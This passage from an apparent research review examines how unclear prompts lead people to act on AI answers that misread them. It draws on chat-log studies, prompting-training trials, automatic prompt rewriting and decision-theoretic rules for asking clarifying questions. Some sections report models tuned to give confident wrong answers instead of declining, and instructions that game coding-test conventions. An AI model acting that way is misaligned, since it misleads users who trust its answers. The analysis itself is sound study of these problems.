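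Anthis and colleagues measured whether people wanted to use the tool, not whether they accepted bad results. Like the planted-error study, theirs did not vary how clear the requests were. Every failure was also easy to see, because the intended diagram was on the screen for comparison. People can't learn from a misreading they don't notice. If the tenant in Edinburgh never finds out that the extra rent was unnecessary, they will think the chatbot was right and have no reason to write a fuller question next time.

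## Records of real use: conversation logs, surveys and incident reports

Experiments can show that people misuse AI answers, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Conversation logs, surveys and incident reports come closer to ordinary use, and some cover hundreds of thousands of people. But they tend to miss the misunderstandings that matter most, which are the ones nobody notices. A log records only what the user typed next, which may be nothing. Survey respondents can report only the misunderstandings they noticed, and an incident report exists only if someone noticed a problem and reported it.

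### What people tell the system

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. A Claude model checked each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use of AI. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that users clarified their goal in about half of the conversations and gave an example of a good result in about 41%.

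The other half may also include clear requests, since someone who wants a sentence translated may have no goal that needs clarifying. A clear goal also doesn't make a request complete, because the tenant could state the goal perfectly ("I want to leave without paying extra rent") and still forget to mention the country. The model classified whole conversations, so a user who clarified the goal in the sixth message, after several bad replies, counts the same as one who did it at the start. Conversations in which users refined their requests were 23.6 percentage points more likely to include a clarified goal, so some users were probably clarifying their goals in response to bad replies.

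Users refined or built on earlier replies in 85.7% of the conversations, but Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, so the sample excludes people who took the first answer and left.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands. Of these sessions, 7.7% had no clear goal. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude therefore made around 30% of the decisions about what to do, many of which the user had presumably left open. This need not be a problem, since handing over decisions is much of the reason for using an agent.

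Sessions with users whom Claude rated as novices at the task reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Verified success means the transcript suggests the user got what they wanted and contains hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. The comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the broad type of occupation.

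The expertise rating was based partly on how precisely users framed their directions, so this is some evidence that clearer requests go better. The evidence is not very clean, because the rating also depended on whether Claude tended to correct the user or the user tended to correct Claude, and the rating and the outcome came from the same transcript. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look like a novice.

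Novices also gave up more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Some of this may be under-reliance, though giving up on a tool that isn't working can also be sensible.

### How often the system asks

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for the steps people and chatbots take to establish that they understand each other. They studied logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access. They compared these with conversations in which a person played the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn.

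| Share of that party's turns | With a chatbot | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User rewords an earlier request | 5% | 4% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User clarifies or asks for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies or asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but the humans in that comparison were the people using the chatbots. The human assistants also clarified in 2% of their turns, so these logs don't show that a chatbot clarifies less than a person would in the same job.

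The gap in follow-up questions, which seek further information rather than resolve a doubt, is more convincing. Users asked 15.6 times as many of these as the chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The researchers who checked the labels often disagreed at first about which questions were clarifications and which were follow-ups, so some of the human assistants' clarifying questions may have been labelled as follow-ups.

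People also corrected misunderstandings far more often with chatbots than with human assistants, although they reworded their requests about as often with both. Among people who used WildChat more than once, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour. However, the tasks in the human conversations were somewhat different, and a labelling model can mislabel a change of mind as a correction.

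Some of the excess information counted in the 45% figure may be useful. A reply that gave the notice periods for both England and Scotland might well count as more than the tenant asked for, but it would have saved them a month's rent.

Researchers can also use the logs to estimate roughly how far the request itself is to blame. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model to predict, from a user's message alone, whether the user's next message would move the conversation forward, seek clarification or try to fix a problem. It scored 0.61 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the wording of a request gave only a little information about what would follow. A stronger model might have predicted better, and the user's next message also depends on the AI's reply, which the model was not given.

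They then collected 1,740 real prompts for which the predictions were both confident and correct, and used them as a benchmark for other models. On prompts labelled as needing a question, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models asked the expected kind only about 2% of the time. Some of the labels are debatable, though. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labelled as needing clarification, but a list of common causes seems a good answer.

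These models are now old, and newer agents do stop to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Claude classified the reasons for these questions and interruptions, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
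|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
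| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 13% is a share of the times Claude stopped, not of all requests. It probably understates how often Claude stopped because information was missing, since an agent that offers a choice of approaches is often responding to something the user did not specify. Neither half of the table includes cases where Claude guessed silently and finished the job. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

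New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If 32% of interruptions in both groups supplied missing context or corrections, such interruptions occurred in roughly 1.6% of turns for new users and 2.9% for experienced users. Counting wrong assumptions that users noticed only after Claude had finished would raise these figures, but they would still exclude those that users never noticed.

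A wrong guess matters more when an agent can act on it. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Some were probably tests or simulations, and Anthropic could not tell how many followed from a misread instruction.

### How often people question an answer

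Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined what people typed immediately after an AI answer. They used 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's reply, from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations. The WildChat data run to July 2025 and the ShareChat data to October 2025.

A language model first judged whether each reply engaged with a claim or recommendation that someone could check, which about three-quarters did. It then gave those replies one of three labels:

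- **Checking** means asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
- **Challenging** means disputing the answer or offering a correction. A reply that both checks and challenges counts as a challenge.
- **Accepting** means carrying on without visibly doing either. The user doesn't have to say they agree.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat) and accepted it in the other 71.3%.

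The 71% is not a rate of over-reliance, because nobody assessed whether the answers were right. If nearly all of them were, questioning more than a quarter would be plenty. Some people who carried on may also have looked the answer up elsewhere. On the other hand, asking "Are you sure?" is a weak check, because the reply comes from the same system that made the claim. The labels are also uncertain. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 81% of the "accepting" labels, 89% of the "checking" ones and 92% of the "challenging" ones.

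The figures also can't be used to tell misreadings from factual errors, because "No, I live in Scotland" would probably count as a challenge, just like "No, that law changed in May."

A more serious gap for the study of reliance is that Biswas and Lin left out every answer that got no reply, because they needed a reply to label. This excludes the last answer in a conversation, which may often be the one people act on. If a tenant reads "two months", closes the chat and writes the letter, that answer is not among the 489,283 pairs.

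More questioning does not necessarily mean worse answers, either. In WildChat, users questioned 20.1% of answers from one version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of answers from a later version of GPT-4o. The later model is unlikely to have been less accurate. People may have asked it harder questions or learned to be more careful.

Users were only slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer when it contained ordinary expressions of doubt, such as "may be". Relative to accepting the answer, the likelihood of checking it was about 10% higher, and that of challenging it was about 4% higher. These are associations, and answers that contain hedges may differ in other ways. Still, they fit the point that a general warning does little to help people recognize an answer that doesn't apply to them.

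Answers also often sounded better sourced than they were. About 32% appeared to cite research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. In a small manual check, about a third of the apparent appeals to authority turned out not to be appeals to authority, which would reduce the 32% to about 21%. The saved records may also lack sources that users could see on screen.

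Both studies found that one problem in a conversation is often followed by another, but they explain this differently. In Shaikh and colleagues' WildChat data, the chance that a user's message tried to fix a problem rose from 12% to 30% if the previous one had done so, which they take as evidence that early failures lead to later ones. Biswas and Lin found that challenges were 24.6 percentage points more common after another challenge than after an acceptance. When they shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, the difference was still 18.3 points, so most of the repetition arises because some conversations contain many challenges, whatever their order. In those conversations, the task may be hard, the user may be wary, or the chatbot may have misunderstood the request from the start.

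People may also check AI output less when they make their requests more carefully. About 12% of the conversations in Anthropic's fluency data produced an artifact, such as a document or an app. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

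Those drops are larger in relative terms than they look in percentage points. Users identified missing context four times as often when they refined their requests as when they did not, a difference of 17.1 points. This implies rates of about 23% and 6%, or 20% across all conversations, so a drop of 5.2 points is a relative drop of about a quarter.

This may be an example of people scrutinizing a result less when their request is clearer, which could cancel out some of the benefit of better prompts. But someone who asks for an app can test it by running it, and that test would not appear in the log. Factual accuracy may also matter less in a page design than in legal advice.

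### Correct answers that did not fit the question

None of these logs record both whether an answer fitted the question and what the person did with it. Zheng, Hao and colleagues recorded both in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, for 315 conversations between 182 university students and ChatGPT-4 in autumn 2023. The students were answering quiz questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. GPT-4o judged whether ChatGPT's answer was correct, whether it addressed the student's question and whether the student followed it. Teaching assistants graded the students' final answers.

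The study counts every wrong answer as irrelevant, so its headline figure of 32.7% irrelevant answers combines wrong answers with those that are irrelevant for other reasons. Adding up its detailed categories separates the two.

| ChatGPT's answer | Conversations | Student followed it | Followed it and got the quiz question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 |
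| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 |

Correct but irrelevant answers, 15% of the total, are the closest thing to misreadings in any of these records. Students almost never followed them but followed more than half of the wrong answers. This seems to be strong evidence against the idea that misreadings cause over-reliance.

The examples weaken that conclusion considerably. One student asked, "Can this be solved using L'Hopital's Rule?" without including the problem. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't give an accurate answer without knowing the question, and Zheng and colleagues counted this reply as irrelevant. Another student asked for a graph, which ChatGPT could not draw. Neither student received advice to follow, and the first reply was roughly how a good chatbot should respond to an incomplete request. The researchers do not report how many of the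 47 replies were of this kind and how many confidently answered the wrong question.

Students got the quiz question wrong in 40 of those 47 conversations (85%), compared with 112 of the 212 in which the answer was correct and relevant (53%). This suggests that incomplete requests more often left students without useful help than misled them. It could also mean that students who struggled with the subject wrote worse prompts.

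Oddly, the table also shows that students who followed a wrong answer got the quiz question right 57% of the time, slightly more often than those who followed a correct and relevant one (50%). Some wrong answers may have contained useful steps, but it seems at least as likely that some of GPT-4o's labels are wrong. The researchers had tested the labels against fewer than 30 hand-labelled conversations, and agreement was just over 85%.

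### Incident reports

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for over-reliance in 1,339 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They gave three language models the same instructions and counted an incident only if all three classified it as a case of people relying on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. One of the researchers checked the models' classifications.

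The number of these incidents grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI came into wider use, and over-reliance accounted for a sustained share of all reported incidents throughout. Wider use and greater interest in reporting would each increase the number of reported incidents even if people were as careful as before.

Requiring all three models to agree probably removed some false alarms but also excluded less obvious cases. The definition also doesn't depend on whether a request was unclear. It covers every kind of AI system, so an incident in which a guard trusted a mistaken face-recognition match could count even if the guard never typed a prompt.

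In the best-known chatbot case, the US lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted a brief with six court decisions that a language model had invented, and a federal court sanctioned them in 2023. The lawyers relied too much on the output, but even this case is not a clear example of a misread request, because the citations were false under any reading of what they asked. Looking up the cases would have helped, but a fuller prompt might not have.

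Mistakes like this one are more likely to appear in incident reports because they are dramatic and easy to prove. A tenant who paid an extra month's rent would be unlikely to make the news, even if they eventually discovered why. To trace an incident to an unclear request, an investigator would also need to know what the person typed and what they were trying to do, which a report describing only the harm leaves out.

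## Trials of better prompting: guidance, training and automatic rewriting

If the tenant in Edinburgh had added "I rent privately in Scotland", the chatbot would probably have given the right notice period. A list of what to mention or a lesson in writing prompts might have led the tenant to add this, or software could have expanded the question before the model answered it. Researchers have tried all three remedies, usually by checking whether the output improved. They know much less about whether people then rely on the output more appropriately.

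### Lists of what to include

Advice to "give context" would not have helped the tenant much, because they would still have had to work out which context mattered. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, developed a method that produces a more specific list for each kind of task. It starts from unclear questions that already have worked answers, because a worked answer often contains the facts that the question left out. For questions about tenancies, it would work roughly like this:

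1. A language model, the "prompt writer", receives the tenant's bare question, a worked answer ("This is a private tenancy in Scotland, so 28 days is enough") and a draft list of what a good prompt includes. The first draft is almost empty.
2. The prompt writer produces a fuller prompt. Software discards it if it copies too much of the answer, and the writer gets up to eight attempts.
3. Another model, the "solver", sees only the new prompt and answers it. Software scores the result against the worked answer.
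4. A further model reads a batch of prompts, answers and scores, then revises the list. If the solver kept failing because the prompts did not name a country, the new list might include "State which country the property is in."
5. The cycle repeats with altered versions of the lists that led to the best scores, which is why the method counts as evolutionary.

The check in step 2 matters because a prompt that contains the answer will always score well. It breaks the text into six-character strings and calculates:

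Overlap = strings in both the prompt and the answer but not the question / strings in the answer but not the question

The limit was between 0.25 and 0.45, depending on the benchmark. Without it, the lists evolved towards dictating the answer. The check cannot catch paraphrases, so some hints may still have got through.

One of the resulting lists, for short Python tasks, has the user state whether a function changes its input, whether the order of items matters and whether a range includes its endpoints. These reminders are useful because a programmer who wants the unique items from a list may care about their order without thinking to say so.

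Richter and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions with missing information. The table shows the percentage that GPT-4.1-mini answered correctly.

| Questions | As originally asked | Rewritten without a list | Rewritten with a list | Gain from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice maths | 24.8 | 54.6 | 89.1 | 34.5 points |
| School arithmetic | 1.1 | 8.9 | 90.6 | 81.7 points |
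| Medical | 87.7 | 74.9 | 90.4 | 15.5 points |
| Python programming | 33.9 | 49.7 | 87.6 | 37.9 points |

The paper describes these as average gains of 15.5 to 81.7%, but the figures are percentage points and come only from the model that gained more. The other model, Qwen3 32B, gained 10.3 to 71.4 points.

The smallest gain, 15.5 points on the medical questions, is measured against rewriting without a list, which made the answers worse than leaving the questions alone. Compared with the original questions, the list added only 2.7 points. The largest gain, 81.7 points on the arithmetic set, mostly reflects how useful it is to have the numbers. The original questions had lost all their context, leaving only something like "How many boys are in the third class?", and with the list, the writer copies the missing numbers from the worked solution.

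A language model played the user in all of these tests. It had the reference answer, so Richter and colleagues call the results an upper bound. Some of the lists would also be hard for a person to follow. The medical list requires examination findings and laboratory values from the reference answer, "so the intended option is unambiguous", but a patient asking what is wrong with them may not have either.

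A tenancy list would suit the tenant better, because they know which country they live in and could find the rest in the lease. But the trial does not show whether they would read the list or understand an item such as "type of tenancy".

### Training people to write prompts

People who learn to write better prompts might not need a list in front of them, and might be able to apply the skill to questions for which nobody has written one. In the most encouraging trial, Ma, Shen and colleagues (*What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, 2024) randomly assigned 30 beginners to one of two kinds of training. Before and after the training, participants saw a working game or specialised chatbot and wrote instructions for reproducing it.

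One group spent 40 minutes practising how to state requirements with an automated tutor, which pointed out what they had missed or got wrong. The tutor could also deliberately misread a vague requirement and show them the resulting program. For example, someone who wrote "Use keys to move pieces" for Tetris might get a version in which the pieces could move upwards. The other group watched a 20-minute video of standard prompting tips and practised with ChatGPT.

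The group that practised stating requirements improved its score by 20%, compared with 1% for the other group. The score combined how many requirements people stated correctly with how many of the intended features appeared in the output. Software that automatically improves prompts helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

Deliberate misreading seems a good way to teach people that their words have more than one meaning. A tenant might learn a lot from seeing the English and Scottish answers to the same question side by side. However, the learners in this trial could look at the finished game to see what they had left out, and the tenant has nothing similar to consult.

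A shorter lesson had a less certain effect. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) compared a 45-minute prompting lesson with a lesson of the same length on reading code, using 55 engineering students. In each of the test's eight puzzles, students worked out a rule from pairs of inputs and outputs, then wrote a prompt for a program that followed it.

| | Prompting lesson | Code-reading lesson |
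|---|---|---|
| Change in test score | +10.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Change in confidence | +35.4 points | +21.9 points |

The difference in test scores was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), with a plausible range from no benefit to about one and a half extra puzzles. Some of the difference may come from familiarity, since only the prompting group had practised on puzzles of this kind. The difference in confidence was significant.

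Students who took the code-reading lesson became much more confident even though their scores hardly changed, which is a little worrying. The researchers measured confidence by asking students how confident they were about writing prompts, completing programming tasks with AI and judging whether the AI's output was correct, then combining the answers. Some of the added confidence may be justified, because reading code could help students spot a faulty program, but the trial did not test whether they had become better at judging output.

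If extra confidence also makes people trust the answers more, it could cancel out the benefit of clearer prompts, as in the earlier invented example.

*Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that comes closer to ordinary use. The researchers asked 300 laypeople to find out about breast or prostate cancer screening from ChatGPT, Gemini or Le Chat. A randomly chosen half first received a brief reminder to ask about the possible consequences of their medical options. Raters who did not know which group each answer came from checked the answers against standards for health information, such as whether they gave the benefits and harms in numbers.

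Without the reminder, the answers earned only about 17% of the available points on one scale and 13% on the other. The reminder raised both scores modestly, but the answers still fell well short of the standards. The low scores are partly due to the instructions, which had participants ask about screening in general, while two-thirds of the points on the second scale depended on information about one particular test. But even the researchers' own well-informed prompts earned less than half of the available points with ChatGPT and Gemini, which means much of the problem was in the models' answers.

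The median prompt was seven words long. The reminder raised the average from 7.3 words to 8.2, which suggests that a brief intervention can get people to type only a little more. A few extra words can be enough, though, as they would have been for the tenant.

Other evaluations relied on weaker measures. *Prompt Coach* (2026) tested an AI tutor for professional software developers, all of whom agreed that it had improved their prompts. But the model that scored the prompts had the same set-up as the part of the tutor that evaluated prompts during training, so developers may have partly learned to write prompts that this evaluator would score highly. Their scores before training were almost unrelated to their years of programming experience (a correlation of 0.11). Expertise in a subject may therefore not be enough to write good prompts about it.

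In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), learners made more organised and precise requests after training. The paper acknowledges that the training did not cover over-reliance.

The five evaluations measured the prompts, the output or people's opinions, but none measured whether people caught bad output. They support the claim that training can improve what people ask for, at least in the short term. To test whether training reduces misuse, researchers could give trained and untrained people some answers that misread their requests and record how many of those answers each group acts on.

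### When software rewrites the prompt

Automatic rewriting requires no extra work from the user. A language model with its own hidden instructions expands the user's short request, and the system acts on the longer version. *DEsignBench* (2023), an early study of the image generator DALL-E 3, describes how ChatGPT expanded a user's request into a detailed description before the generator made an image. Users could avoid this by asking ChatGPT to repeat their prompt exactly, but only if they knew it was rewriting prompts.

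The best evidence on how automatic prompt rewriting affects people comes from *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026). In December 2023, the researchers gave people a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. They randomly assigned each person to the older DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with rewriting largely switched off, or to DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt. Participants did not know that the system might change their prompts. In mid-2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with a different task, designing a logo from a short brief.

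| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 1,893 | 1,857 |
| Advantage of DALL-E 3 over DALL-E 2, with little rewriting | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Advantage of DALL-E 3 over DALL-E 2, with rewriting | 0.0069 | 0.8337 |
| Effect of rewriting on the advantage | −58% | +3.2% (not significant) |
| Share of the advantage that came from people changing their prompts | 48% | 7% (not significant) |

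The first two rows of results use different scales for the two tasks, so only the percentages are comparable. The picture score measures similarity to the target. The logo score comes from millions of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 nano judged pairs of designs. The researchers also tried human judges, who often disagreed with each other.

When people were copying a picture, automatic prompt rewriting removed more than half the benefit of the better model (the plausible range is 40% to 76%). That benefit was fairly small to begin with, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The true effect of rewriting may be somewhat larger, because the researchers could not switch it off completely in the comparison group.

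The 58% figure also appears in Jahani and colleagues' 2024 preprint, which covered only the picture task and concluded that automated rewriting could not replicate people's own changes. The published version concludes more cautiously that rewriting can help modestly when it suits the user's goal and can do harm when it does not.

A person copying a picture knows exactly what they want, so any detail that GPT-4 invents is likely to be wrong. Someone designing a logo may be happy with many different results, and an invented detail might improve the design. The tenant's question is more like the picture task, because the right answer depends on a fact the tenant knows but the system doesn't have. But these were image generators, the first of which is now several years out of date, and a modern chatbot may rewrite questions more carefully.

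People copying pictures had another advantage over the tenant because they could see the target. Those using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than those using DALL-E 2 did, without being told to, and repeated attempts gave them a chance to learn what worked. In the cancer screening trial, by contrast, people who often used chatbots for health information got worse answers than those who seldom did, after adjusting for general experience with chatbots. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if people rarely find out that a health answer was poor.

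### How rewriting can hide a guess

Suppose that software expands the tenant's question into a nearly complete one, "How much notice must a private tenant in England give to end a tenancy?", before passing it to the model. Because the question now specifies England, there is no need for the model's answer to check the country or begin with "In England". "Two months" is then a good answer to the expanded question. The software made the wrong guess earlier, when it rewrote the question, and the tenant never saw that guess.

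Automatic rewriting is harmless if the added detail comes from something the user has supplied, such as a saved address in Edinburgh. Otherwise, the added detail is a guess. The rewritten benchmark questions in earlier tests gave better results largely because the rewriting models had seen the official answers.

Richter and colleagues found a similar problem when they used two existing programs to optimise the standing instructions that go with each question. Like rewriting the question itself, this aims to get better answers without asking the user for anything. On the arithmetic questions with no numbers, GPT-4.1-mini originally declined to answer 94.6% of the time, which was usually the right response. With one program's instructions, it declined only 15.8% of the time, yet its accuracy barely changed, from 1.1% to 1.2%. In most cases, it apparently now gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

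The programs optimised for correct answers, so a lucky guess scored higher than declining to answer. In the Python tests, one program produced instructions to infer the most likely behaviour from the usual conventions of coding tests. That might raise a test score slightly, but a user with unusual needs would get code that didn't meet them.

Showing people the rewritten question above the reply would reduce the risk, because they could see everything the system had assumed to fill in the gaps. But it would take up screen space, and some people would not read it.

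### General improvements that make answers worse

A simpler automatic method adds the same general rules to every prompt. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested this on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models had to extract information in a fixed format, answer questions from supplied documents and cite them, and follow instructions.

Stricter instructions about the form of the output helped both models with extraction. But after general rules were added to the user's prompt, Qwen met the requirements on 9 of 30 document questions, down from 26. The effect depended on the model and on where in the prompt the rules went.

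Commey built the 30 cases for each task by varying a smaller set of handwritten ones, so they are not 30 independent tests. Both models are also far weaker than those in current chatbots, and the study did not test unclear questions. It is good evidence that general rules can do harm, but not of how often they do.

The same thing can happen with expert advice. Richter and colleagues tried an expert-written guideline on three sets of coding tasks that were supposed to be complete already. The overall success rate rose from 72.8% to 77.7%, but only one set improved. The rate fell by 1 and 6 percentage points on the other two.

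For the tenant, a rule such as "Be brief and direct" could easily backfire, because it might remove "In England" from the start of the reply. Anyone adding general rules to a chatbot should therefore test them on unclear requests as well as clear ones.

### Who should do the work?

One objection to prompting advice is that it gives users a job that the system should do. Developers promote chatbots as tools that understand ordinary language, so it seems unfair to blame the tenant for writing that way. More importantly, the tenant cannot follow the advice, however hard they try, if they do not know that the country matters.

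Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, partly agree with the objection. They argue that prompting cannot replace knowledge of the subject, and worry that treating it as a special skill encourages people to polish their prompts instead of learning enough to judge the answers. Where users lack that knowledge, they think the system's design should do more to help, for example by making sources easier to inspect. They divide responsibility among developers, institutions, users and society according to the influence each has. On this view, a developer would be responsible for a chatbot that hides its guesses, but the tenant would still have some responsibility for checking before sending a legal notice.

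The usual reply to the objection is that some of the missing facts are known only to the user. A better model would have more legal information, but the user would still have to tell it where the flat is and what the tenant agreed with the landlord. Ma and colleagues make the same argument about software, where the features people want are hard to predict, so users have to specify them. The optimisation results support this argument, since neither optimisation program recovered much of the accuracy lost to missing information.

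Both sides are partly right, because the tenant knows that the flat is in Edinburgh and the developer is better placed to know that this matters. General prompting advice fails because the tenant has to know both, while hidden rewriting requires the system to know where the flat is. A list for tenancy questions divides the work more sensibly, because someone who knows the law decides what to include and the tenant only has to fill it in.

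The list would still take up people's time, including those who did not need it. In the earlier invented example, 4 out of 100 people who asked about notice periods acted on a wrong answer. If a short form took each of the 100 people 20 seconds, they would spend about 33 minutes on it in total. Preventing four mistakes that could each cost a month's rent would easily justify that time. The same form would annoy someone who only wanted another word for "happy", and people who see too many pointless forms will probably stop reading them.

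The tenant is also unlikely to look for a list, so the chatbot would have to recognise that the question was about tenancies and show the right one. A chatbot that can do this could compare the list with the question and ask only for what is missing. When Richter and colleagues had a model use its list this way with a simulated user, the model's success rate on the incomplete Python tasks rose by about 33 percentage points.

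## Teaching models when to ask a clarifying question

Someone who knows tenancy law can list the facts a chatbot should ask about, but nobody can write such a list for everything people ask, so for most requests the model has to judge whether a missing detail is worth a question. Even models released in 2026 seldom ask when only one detail is missing, probably partly because of how developers train them.

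### Why immediate answers win in training

Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons. A rater, either a person or another language model, sees a request with two possible replies and picks the better one, and training makes replies like that one more likely. Suppose a user asks how much notice they must give on a flat, and the rater has to choose between "You must give two months' notice" and "Which country is the flat in?" The first reply looks complete, and the rater never sees the better answer that the question would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models tend to assume one interpretation of an ambiguous request.

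Some early evidence comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), which some of the same researchers wrote before the study of chat logs. The researchers took conversations in which a human expert taught English, gave emotional support or asked for donations, and had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message at each point. GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the expert's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement such as "I see".

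The researchers then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on a synthetic set of comparisons called UltraFeedback. The longer this preference training lasted, the less often the model used these three devices at the same points as people did. Earlier training on following instructions had no such effect. The comparisons may explain the decline, since 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

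This is weaker evidence about clarifying questions than it first appears. In the emotional support conversations, Mistral's rate of clarifying questions was 0.5% before preference training and 0.9% after it, a difference well within the margin of error. The human supporters' rate was only 3%. Mistral's timing matched people's less closely after the training, but the match was poor to begin with. The comparisons were also synthetic, so they may not reflect what human raters prefer. However, in models that other researchers had trained on human feedback, the three devices became 7% to 12% less common after preference training.

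Later work supports this. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, describe a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply guessed the settings and supplied code, which turned out to be wrong, and the other asked which settings the user wanted. A language model that rated the helpfulness of each reply in isolation scored the guess higher. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found a tendency in reward models, which stand in for raters during training, to favour replies that answer "plainly and upfront" without digression. This tendency could count against clarifying questions, since even a short, relevant one delays the answer.

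The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ask, but this does not teach it when a question is worthwhile. When Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 this instruction in the emotional support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%. Its clarifying questions remained rare, and their timing agreed with people's slightly less than would be expected by chance.

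### The value-of-information rule

Decision theory has a rule for this, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to papers from 1956 and 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. A system should ask if:

Expected value after the user's reply − cost of asking > expected value of the best immediate answer

Whether a model should ask a clarifying question depends on how uncertain it is about the user's intent, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much effort the question would require from the user.

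In an invented example, a right answer is worth 10 points to the tenant, a wrong one that they act on costs them 20, and a question costs 1. Let *p* be the probability that the flat is in England, the likelier reading. Answering for England at once is worth:

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20

If the chatbot asks and the reply resolves the ambiguity, the result is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Asking is better when 30*p* − 20 is less than 9, or when *p* is below about 0.97, so the chatbot should ask even if nine out of ten such questions come from England.

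If the tenant always notices a wrong guess and can correct it with one more message, a wrong guess is still worth 8. An immediate answer is worth 10*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 + 2*p*, so asking is better only if *p* is below 0.5. If England and Scotland are the only possibilities, the likelier one has a probability of at least 0.5, so asking is never better than answering immediately.

The request, the chatbot's uncertainty and the cost of a question are the same in both cases. How easily the tenant notices and fixes an error makes all the difference. Most groups of users will fall somewhere between the two extremes:

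| Share of wrong guesses that users notice and fix | Ask if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 75% | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

The threshold for asking hardly changes until users catch nearly every error, because one missed error does as much harm as many questions. A developer who assumes that people will speak up when an answer is wrong could therefore build a chatbot that asks far too little. That assumption is reasonable when the error is a wrong joke in a wedding toast, but much less so when it is a wrong notice period.

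Stating the assumption changes the calculation. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and tenants notice 10% of wrong guesses when the assumption is silent, but 90% when the answer begins "In England". The silent guess is then worth 7.3, the question 9 and the stated assumption 9.5. If *p* is only 0.6, the question is still worth 9, but the stated assumption falls to 8.1. OpenAI's sample replies about Rochester and the Giants fit the same pattern.

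### Applying the rule with a language model

A real chatbot does not know *p* or the user's costs, so it has to estimate them. In Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method, a model lists the possible intents with a probability for each, predicts how the user might reply to a candidate question, and estimates how much the reply would improve the final choice. One test mixed two guessing games, in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. A system that asks until it reaches a fixed level of confidence treats both games alike, although a mistake matters more in the disease game. Across four kinds of task, the value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

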